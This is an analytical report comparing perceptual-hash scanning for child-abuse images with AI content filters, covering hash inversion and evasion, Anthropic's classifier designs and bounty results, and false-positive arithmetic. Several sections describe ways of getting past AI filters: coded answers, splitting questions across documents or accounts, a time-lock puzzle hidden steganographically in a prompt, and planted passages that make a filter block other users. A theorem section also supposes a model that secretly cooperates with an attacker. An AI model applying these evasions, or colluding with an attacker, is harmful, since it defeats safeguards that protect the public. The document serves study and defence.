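Child-safety organisations share hashes partly because they can't share the images. Victims may also rely on being able to share a hash without sharing the image. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. The user's device computes a hash and sends only the hash to NCMEC, which shares it with participating platforms so they can look for copies. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports covering 89,000 hashes. NCMEC told users on the service's website that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes.

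Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested that assurance in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They found that Take It Down used PDQ and trained an image-generating network on 1,000 celebrity photos paired with their hashes. They then used the network to try to reconstruct faces from the hashes of other celebrity photos. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015.

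The reconstructions resembled the originals in hair colour, hair length and face shape, and sometimes showed some of the background. Reconstruction worked for PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, arguably best for PhotoDNA. Hawkes and colleagues concluded that services should treat hashes almost as carefully as the original images.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) were less alarmed in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tried to reconstruct handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a more varied collection of photos from their hashes. They had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and even then the faces were not recognisable. The attack failed on the varied photos. Their explanation is that digits look much like other digits, and faces like other faces, so a network can fill in a typical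 face and adjust a few details.

The celebrity faces are limited evidence, since real intimate photos vary far more in pose and setting. But hashes still aren't safe. Deryck and colleagues exploited the mathematics of PhotoDNA to recover the rough shapes in pictures from their hashes. Struppek and colleagues showed that a NeuralHash can reveal what kind of thing is in a picture, with up to 52% accuracy in some categories.

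Anyone who has a photo can also compute its hash and look for it in a leaked list. An abuser could therefore find out that a victim had reported a picture, without reconstructing any images.

The claim that images "cannot be recreated" from their hashes is too strong, though the evidence so far doesn't show that a stranger could identify a victim from a hash alone. Organisations should therefore not share these hashes as if they were anonymous. Hawkes and colleagues recommend matching hashes cryptographically, as Apple's system would have done.

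### The case that the hashes are robust

Madden and colleagues also dispute the findings on evasion and collisions. They argue that earlier researchers gave attackers too many attempts, allowed too much visible distortion, or set too low a bar for success. In their own tests, they tried several attack methods on 100 photos. The attacker had black-box access, could run the hash about 5,000 times per image, and had to keep the changes small.

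| | Best result for evasion | Best result for forced matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **PhotoDNA** | 92% | 0% |
| **PDQ** | 1% | 0% |
| **NeuralHash** | 28% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust. The figures support this for PDQ, but a hash that an attacker can evade 92% of the time does not seem robust.

The zeros for forced matches don't rule out such attacks, because they depend on a strict threshold. Madden and colleagues counted a forced match only if the altered picture's hash differed from the target's in at most 10% of its bits. Prokos and colleagues accepted a PDQ match when up to 90 of the 256 bits (about 35%) differed, a threshold based on how well PDQ separated ordinary photos. An attacker only has to meet the scanner's threshold, so the stricter test may miss attacks that would work in practice.

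Madden and colleagues counted an evasion attack as successful only if it changed the hash by at least 30%. That threshold is reasonable for PDQ, but if Apple's system needed identical hashes, as Rescorla described, a much smaller change would have been enough to evade NeuralHash.

The limit on attempts makes sense for a server, which can slow down or block a user who keeps submitting nearly identical pictures, but much less sense for software on the attacker's own phone. Jain and colleagues needed far more attempts against PDQ, up to eight million by Madden and colleagues' count, but an attacker with a copy of the hash can make those attempts without anyone noticing.

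Madden and colleagues also tried randomly flipping a tenth of the hash's bits to make the attacker's feedback less reliable. This reduced the best evasion rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. If the scan ran on a user's phone, the provider would have to stop the user from removing the random changes, so tampering would again be a problem.

### How much the attacker's access matters

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Double Down on Defense*, testing eight perceptual hashes that use neural networks. Attackers who knew a hash's internals evaded it 98.6% of the time on average, while attackers without that knowledge succeeded 20.6% of the time. Keeping the internals secret therefore helped a good deal, but a one-in-five success rate would still be a serious weakness.

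Sun and colleagues then added a defence that reduced the averages to 11.8% and 1.3%. It makes a barely visible change to each reference image before publication, so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold. It also compares many slightly noisy versions of the reference and the upload instead of making a single comparison.

These are large improvements, but the defence suits a photo agency better than a child-safety organisation. Nobody can alter an abuse image before publication if it is already circulating, and offenders would still have the originals. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't interfere with the matching software or its random noise. A company can enforce that on its own server, but less easily on the attacker's phone.

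Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel regard building a perceptual hash that withstands attackers who know its design as a much harder open problem than building one that resists black-box attacks. They see no way to keep the design secret once it is on everyone's phone, so client-side scanning cannot avoid this problem. The general finding to test on AI filters is therefore that an attacker who can run a detector at home can search it for errors in private for as long as it takes.

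## Do filters on AI models fail in the same ways?

People have found ways past the filters on hosted AI models, much as researchers found ways past image hashes. The filter runs on the company's servers, so an attacker has to send every attempt to the company rather than test it in private. But the filter has to recognise a whole category of information in any wording, which is harder than recognising copies of particular pictures, as a hash does.

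Anthropic has described two generations of its filters in detail: Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026. The company tested both mainly on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a trained filter

A hash list starts with confirmed abuse images, whereas Anthropic's filters start with the written rules of the constitution. Sharma and colleagues had a language model that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added ordinary requests from outside contractors, so the filters would learn to let such requests through.

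With this method a company can cover a new danger fairly quickly, because it can write a new rule and generate examples without waiting for anyone to commit the offence. The rules have to describe permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, or the filters block too much.

Because the output filter scores an answer while the model is still writing it, it has to learn which openings tend to lead to harmful answers. Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer, and Sharma and colleagues trained the filter to predict that label after every token. (In an early test, one apparent jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.)

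### Why Anthropic rebuilt it

Attackers got past the separate input and output filters by having the model answer in coded terms, or by scattering pieces of a question through a long, harmless-looking document. An "exchange classifier", which reads both sides of the conversation, replaced the two filters. It was a larger model than the old output filter, so the filtering took about 50% more compute.

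To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier can flag harmless exchanges without annoying users, because the system doesn't refuse an exchange just because it was flagged. But the smaller classifier still had to run on all traffic, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

In the final version, Anthropic replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

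$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $w$ is the weights, and $b$ is a constant. A high score $z_t$ suggests that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

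One alarming word could push the score up for a moment, so the system uses a running average over recent tokens. If the average is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. About 5.5% of traffic gets that far. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

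Suppose an attacker disguises a request well enough that the classifier scores it −2, meaning "probably harmless", but the probe scores it 4. The final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, which may still be high enough to block the request.

This only helps if the two checks make different mistakes, which was also Rescorla's question about Apple's second hash. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break a system). The scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was adapting them to fool both checks at once.

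### What the attackers found

In the first bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine got more than six answers by that standard, but Sharma and colleagues think that many of these exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points.

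This prototype was very strict and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so we can't infer much from its strength about a filter that a company could sell. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but over the next two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

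In the later tests, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities". An attack counted as one if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
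| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The rate falls by almost three-quarters from the first row to the last, but the counts are small. If the last system had been as weak as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as weak as the system in the third row, that chance would have been about 48%. These estimates treat vulnerabilities as independent random events, which is crude because one attacker's good idea can produce several. Anthropic also changed the model behind the filters between some of the tests, and changed the questions and bounty rules for the third test.

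There is some evidence that the newest design is harder to break than the original, but almost none that it is harder to break than the design just before it. The saving in computation is much better established. Anthropic cut the computation the exchange classifier needs by a factor of about 40, without any visible loss of strength.

The bounty participants did not find a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The figures in the table therefore depend a good deal on who was attacking. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's system card that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in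 2026.

### What the percentages measure

Several of the published percentages look comparable but have different denominators.

The 2025 filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier filters' computation, not the model's. Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% if it guards Claude Opus 4.0. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The match is partly luck, because Opus is a different, more expensive model, and the filters in the table's first row are not quite the ones that added 23.7%.

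In one test in the 2025 paper, Claude also blocked about 14% of jailbreak attempts using only its own refusal training. In another, it let about 14% through. The results differ because the tests used different prompts. For the first, Sharma and colleagues generated attacks automatically and kept only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. For the second, they used a random tenth of the prompts that bounty participants had typed. People had altered many of those prompts so heavily that even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time.

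On the participants' prompts, an input filter reduced the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The last figure is an average over many people's attempts, most of which would have failed without the filters. A determined attacker's chance of success may be higher, because an attacker who finds one good method can keep using it.

### Attacking a filter that stays on the server

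An attacker with a copy of PDQ can make millions of tries unnoticed, but on a hosted model every try goes through an account, and those the filter catches leave a record. Anthropic says that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if it found a weakness. It did none of this during the demonstration, so the participants had an easier target than a real attacker would. Attackers can open new accounts, so monitoring makes the search slower and harder but doesn't end it.

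An attacker also gets less useful feedback from a model than from a hash. After altering a photo, an attacker can compute how much its hash has changed and see that the photo still looks right. But an attacker who has extracted instructions for making a toxin can't easily tell whether they are correct, and a novice would have to try them to find out. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, but no real attacker has such a grader.

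The number of successes an attacker needs also differs. Getting one altered abuse image past a scanner is a complete success, and other people can copy it. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues' most successful participant in the first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a good answer at each step, the chance of getting good answers to all ten steps would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The real chance would be higher, because attackers can retry failed questions and look some things up in textbooks. Still, the need for many good answers explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about single harmful answers. A filter against sexual images of real people lacks this advantage, because a single picture that gets through does the harm.

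Filters are also easier to repair on a server. Replacing a weak perceptual hash would require the organisations that hold the original images to hash them all again, and every platform to switch to the new hash. With client-side scanning, every phone would need the update as well. An AI company can retrain a filter and replace it overnight. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the design of its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 after British and American government testers found weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

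Hash inversion has no close equivalent for filters like Anthropic's. The training examples are synthetic and Anthropic has published the rules, so someone who extracted information from the filter might learn how to evade it but would not recover a picture of a victim. (A classifier trained on real abuse images is another matter.)

A filter that runs on a server can still be weak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It put the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. All four are hosted services, so the large differences must come from how much effort each company puts into its safeguards and how well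 it designs them.

A separate filter can also make up for mistakes in the model's own training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading biosecurity screening. An early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused the test's requests when the separate biology classifiers were switched off, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused even without the classifiers.

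### Any wording and any code

An offender who alters a listed photo has to keep it recognisable, which limits how much he can change, whereas the same instructions can be written in Finnish, as a dialogue, as a computer program or in a code that the user has just invented. Anthropic's training examples include many such variations, and Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds generally made the filters more robust, though nobody can list them all in advance.

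Scanning has a similar weakness. If Ana's phone checks photos before sending them, she can first put a photo in a password-protected file. The file looks like random data to the scanner, and Ben opens it with the password. This defeats the scanner completely without altering the picture.

The trick is harder to use on a model, because the model takes Ben's place. It has to decode the request, work out the answer and perhaps encode that too, which makes it worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, which is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may get bad advice.

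This protection may not last. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the gap between 49% and 32.3% already shows that some disguises reduce a model's performance much less than others. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact. Better models are presumably also better at working with disguised text.

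David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no filter based on the meaning of a model's output can be complete. If the user and the model share a reversible code, any string of characters might encode a forbidden text, and a filter without the code can't rule that out. They also pointed out that a user can ask for several pieces of information, each harmless by itself, and combine them afterwards.

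Anthropic's exchange classifier is a partial answer to the argument about codes, because it reads the conversation in which the user normally has to explain the code to the model. It is a much weaker answer to the argument from separate pieces, because the user can request the pieces in different conversations, from different accounts, or from different companies' models, so that no single filter receives all of them. Image scanners rarely have this problem, since half an abuse image is usually still recognisable as one.

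### What the impossibility theorem proves

Ball, Gluch and colleagues went further in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and proved theorems about filters on both prompts and outputs. The theorems apply to filters that have access to the text but not to the model's internal workings, and they assume that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

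Their main theorem is about prompts. Suppose innocent users send a wide variety of prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Then there is a language model, and a way of writing malicious prompts for it, for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time for anyone who doesn't know a shortcut. A small example starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can skip most of the work. She computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the answer from $2^4 = 16$. A real puzzle would use billions of squarings and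 a number so large that nobody else could find its two factors, so everyone else would need a long time to get the answer.

The attacker creates such a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. She then hides the bits in ordinary text. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words, so she can use the bits to make those choices instead. If "good" and "great" are equally likely at some point, she could write "good" for a 0 and "great" for a 1. The result reads like any other prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell that the prompt hides a request.

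The main limit on the result is that the model has to be built for the purpose. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical oddity. That is a fair reason not to promise a perfect filter. But the theorem doesn't measure how often a particular filter fails on a particular model, and it doesn't apply to typical users, who don't hide time-lock puzzles in their prompts.

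The theorem's condition that the filter must be faster than the model is realistic. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone with a filter as capable as the model could use it as the model, and would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Anthropic's 2025 prototype did not meet the condition, because its filters were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Later versions used smaller classifiers to save money, which brings them closer to the situation in the theorem.

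The theorem does not cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the model's activations. If a model decoded a hidden request, some trace of the request would presumably appear in those activations, and a probe might detect it, though no one has proved that it would.

More powerful filters can also fail. In two further theorems, Ball and colleagues assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with her or by publishing a key that she can use to encrypt requests. Malicious prompts then get past any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one as capable as the model. They also prove that filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them fail if the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

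Ball and colleagues also prove that there are models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This result is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model did. However, the proof also requires a specially constructed standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Under this standard, an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution is harmful.

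Some answers are harmful in ways that are very hard to see in the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. Weapons instructions fit this description less well, because a novice has to be able to read and follow them. If they are in plain language, a filter should be able to read them too. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

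They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and that a model's intelligence and its judgement have to go together. This follows from the theorems as a claim about guarantees, but it would be too strong as practical advice, because a filter that stops most real attacks is worth having even if someone could design a model that defeats it.

### Making a filter block someone else

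An attacker can use a hash collision to get an innocent person flagged. Text filters allow a simpler version of this attack, because AI assistants read a lot of text that their users did not write. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to summarise 20 web pages, and one of them contains a passage about producing nerve gas. If the filter also checks web pages, as the filters on Claude Fable 5 do, the passage could trigger it and end her task, even though her request was harmless.

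The person who planted the passage would not need to know anything about how the filter works, unlike someone making a collision. The planted text does belong to a prohibited category, so the filter classifies it correctly. The text can also be somewhere Ana is unlikely to look, such as in a comment in a long program. A company could use such passages to keep competitors' AI agents from reading its website, and a malware author could include one hoping that AI security tools would refuse to analyse the program.

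Some features of Anthropic's design would make this attack harder. The probe averages its scores over a run of tokens, so a single alarming word should not be enough to trigger it. The exchange classifier looks at the answer in context, so a summary that leaves out the dangerous details might pass. But Cunningham and colleagues note that in a system that checks answers as they appear, a single flag blocks everything after it. And an attacker who finds one passage that works can put it on thousands of pages.

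In most cases Ana would only lose some work, but it would be worse if the flags counted against her account. A threshold for account review, like Apple's 30 matches, would protect her from one unlucky web page, but it would help less if she ran an automated agent that opened the same page every hour. A human reviewer who saw the whole conversation could probably work out where the passage came from, as long as the company recorded which text Ana typed and which the assistant fetched.

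The company could set the filter to ignore text from outside sources, but attackers would then hide their own requests in files and web pages, as they did when they scattered questions through long documents. It may be better to discard the page that set off the filter and let the assistant continue with the other 19.

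## Why can an accurate scanner still flag mostly innocent people?

A scanner flags some innocent people even when nobody attacks it. How often this happens depends on how accurate the scanner is and how rare prohibited material is. If nearly everything it checks is innocent, even a tiny error rate can produce far more false flags than there are prohibited images.

### From error rates to precision

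Suppose a scanner checks $N$ images. A share $b$ of them (the base rate) is prohibited, and the scanner detects a share $d$ of those. It also wrongly flags a share $f$ of the innocent images (the false-positive rate). That makes $Nbd$ correct flags and $N(1-b)f$ false ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a probability. $N$ cancels out, so a service that doubles in size gets twice as many false flags but the same precision. When prohibited images are rare, $1-b$ is almost 1, so most flags are false whenever $f$ is larger than $bd$.

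If a service carries a billion images a day and one in a million is prohibited, it carries 1,000 prohibited images a day. A scanner with a 90% detection rate finds 900 of them.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | about 10 | 99% |

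The scanner in the first row handles 99.9% of innocent images correctly, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is right. If its errors are independent, a person who sends ten innocent images a day has a 97% chance of at least one false flag within a year. With the scanner in the last row, the chance is about 1 in 27,000.

"Accuracy", the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate on this service. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning by messaging and email companies, cites research in which software detected grooming with 92% accuracy. Nobody can work out from that figure how many false alarms the software would raise on a real service without knowing what share of the test conversations contained grooming.

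### Known images, new images and grooming

List matching can plausibly reach the last row of the table, because it only has to recognise copies of particular pictures. Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with hashes of NCMEC's collection and got three false matches. The Commission gives a much lower rate for PhotoDNA, at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to a 2019 document by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found no explanation of how he arrived at it. The same number appears in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, so it may have started as a target.

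The rate also depends on the length of the list and the kind of picture. At PhotoDNA's strict threshold, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match among roughly 20 billion possible pairs of celebrity photos, and none in an equally large set of photos without people. A scanner compares each new photo with the whole list, so a new portrait checked against a million similar portraits would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match. A real list isn't made up of celebrity portraits, though, and one false match is weak evidence for any rate.

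(Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate that at PhotoDNA's looser threshold, 16% of 100 million face photos would have a false match. This counts matches of the photos with one another, so it isn't the rate at which a scanner would flag people.)

Classifying new images is harder. The Commission writes that the child-safety organisation Thorn can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". By the formula above, both figures can be true only if about a tenth of the images scanned are prohibited. Microsoft, which scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. At that base rate, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% detection would have a precision of about 0.24%, and would have produced more than nine million false flags over the year. The true base rate must be somewhat higher, since Microsoft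 can't count what it missed, but it would have to be about 37,000 times the measured rate to reach a tenth.

A company can flag fewer innocent people by raising the classifier's threshold, though it will then miss more real cases, or by checking only items that are already suspicious, which raises the base rate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) takes the second approach to detecting grooming. Under the regulation, suspicion should rest on objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.

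### Apple's one in a trillion

Apple's 2021 design reduced false alarms in another way, by flagging an account only after about 30 matches. Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo, more than 30 times the rate it had measured, and a photo library larger than any real customer's. It then set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

If errors are rare and independent, the number of false matches in a library follows a Poisson distribution. With $n$ photos and an error rate $f$, the expected number is $\lambda = nf$, and

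$$P(\text{30 or more}) = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Apple did not publish the library size it assumed, but Rescorla points out in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that it can be calculated. It is about 5.8 million photos. A library that size would have about six false matches on average and a one-in-a-trillion chance of 30 or more. For a library of 10,000 photos, the chance of 30 or more is less than 1 in $10^{92}$.

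Apple sometimes described its figure as the chance "per year", but the calculation covers the whole library, however long the owner took to fill it, so "per account" is the more natural reading.

These tiny numbers depend on the errors being independent, meaning that one false match doesn't make another more likely. In real photo libraries it often would, because people take many shots of the same scene. Suppose a billion users each have one run of 30 almost identical photos, and NeuralHash gives all the photos in a run the same hash, as Apple intended. Assuming independence, the calculation predicts that none of those users would pass the threshold by accident, but about 1,000 would at Apple's assumed error rate and about 30 at the measured rate.

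This example is too pessimistic because many runs of duplicate photos would not match as a block. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gave different hashes to about 65% of the photos they considered duplicates. This failure to recognise copies would have protected some innocent users.

Errors can also accumulate because a person keeps photographing the same kind of thing. NeuralHash produced 12 false matches among the celebrity faces and 270 when the researchers blurred the photos heavily. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Sarah Jamie Lewis objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about the photos in Apple's test, except that a separate set of about 500,000 was pornographic. (That set produced no false matches.) If someone had 100,000 photos of a kind that NeuralHash got wrong once in 10,000 times, the chance of passing the threshold would be about 1 in 4 million, which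 is small but 250,000 times higher than Apple's limit.

Rescorla thought Apple's procedure was fairly reasonable for accidental errors but useless against deliberate collisions. Apple's second hash would probably also have rejected most runs of accidental matches. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) concluded that Apple would see harmless users' pictures "very seldom, if ever".

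The threshold also lets some offenders through. If the scanner recognises 80% of listed images, a person with 35 of them has about a 27% chance of reaching 30 matches, while a person with 100 is almost certain to.

Thresholds work much less well for classifiers. A parent who photographs a child's rash will probably take several pictures, and a classifier that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the rest. For grooming, a scanner that waited for 30 alarming conversations would act too late to protect the child.

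### What companies and police have found

Companies that scan messages in the EU have to report their errors, but they count different things.

| Company | What it counted | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | List matches that human reviewers rejected | 18 of 1,576 (1.1%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.5%) |
| Yubo, a social app | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
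| Meta | Items it acted on and later restored | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.3%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.1%) |

These figures are all shares of flagged items, so none of them is a false-positive rate. Google's figures imply a precision of about 99%, as the theory predicts for a good list matcher.

Yubo's figures cover only new CSAM and grooming, and they are far better than those in the first row of the worked example. If one in a million of the items it checked were prohibited, Yubo would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 7 million to reach 87% precision. More likely, grooming is much more common than that in the conversations it checks, or the software flags only the most blatant cases. Yubo's error ratio doesn't show how much grooming the software misses.

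Meta's percentages are the least informative, because a decision against an innocent user counts as correct if the user doesn't appeal. In 2024 users appealed about 5% of the items. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) warned that reversals on appeal don't necessarily match the statistical definition of a false positive. It also says that LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed only 31 of 75 suspected files from the EU in the second half of 2021, and that most of the 31 were new images.

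Police figures look much worse. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The BKA judged 106,353 of them criminally relevant under German law, so about 48% were not. In 2023, according to a Bundestag document, 89,336 of the 180,287 reports received were relevant, so about half were not.

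A report can be irrelevant to the police even if the scanner worked perfectly, so such percentages aren't the scanner's error rate, although opponents of scanning often treat them that way. The Commission's 2023 report mentions material that shows exploitation but isn't criminal under national law. A picture can match an entry on the list exactly and still be legal in Germany.

Other reports concern real crimes that the police can't pursue. NCMEC classed 51% of its reports in 2022 as "informational", because they contained too little information to start an investigation or because the image was already circulating widely and many people had reported it. Denmark opened only 2,097 cases in 2024 from 10,918 reports, perhaps partly because several reports can concern the same suspect.

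The German figure therefore gives a rough upper limit on false matches among the reports that reached the BKA. It doesn't measure the scanner's own precision, because company reviewers may already have removed many mistakes and NCMEC's reports don't all come from scanning private messages. In 2024, only 36% of NCMEC's reports about the EU came from chat, messaging or email services.

NCMEC's totals are even less useful as a measure of accuracy. Reports worldwide rose from 31.9 million in 2022 to 35.9 million in 2023, then fell to 19.9 million in 2024. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Neither change shows that scanners became more or less accurate.

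### Two fathers and their doctors

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on two fathers whom Google had flagged over medical photos. One of them, a San Francisco man she called Mark, noticed in February 2021 that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photos before a video consultation, so he took some with his Android phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

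The phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Two days after taking them, Mark lost his Google account, including his email, contacts and family photos. He also lost his mobile number, because Google was his phone company. He explained the infection in his appeal, but Google refused to restore the account.

Google had also reported him. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had trouble telling him so because Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report but still didn't get his account back. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that month, after a doctor asked for photos of his son. The police cleared him too, but he permanently lost his account.

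The classifier had correctly detected a naked child. The mistake was to conclude that the picture showed abuse, which the image alone could not confirm or rule out, because a medical photo and an abusive one may look much the same. Google's process included human review, but a reviewer who sees only the picture has no more context than the classifier and is likely to make the same mistake.

Google stood by its decisions. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. It also said it had later found a video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed an innocent family moment with his wife and son, but he could no longer open the account to check.

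### Who pays for the false alarms

Company reviewers are the first to deal with false flags. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per picture, the million false flags a day in the worked example would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 people working eight-hour days. A large company could afford that, since Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators by Abelson and colleagues' count. The greater harm is that strangers would look at a million innocent private pictures every day, many of them presumably of people's children.

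Police then receive what the reviewers pass on. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said its officers were already overwhelmed. The BKA sorted through the 205,000 reports from 2024 and sent about 16,000 cases to the German states. It has since expanded its specialised units, according to a later Bundestag document.

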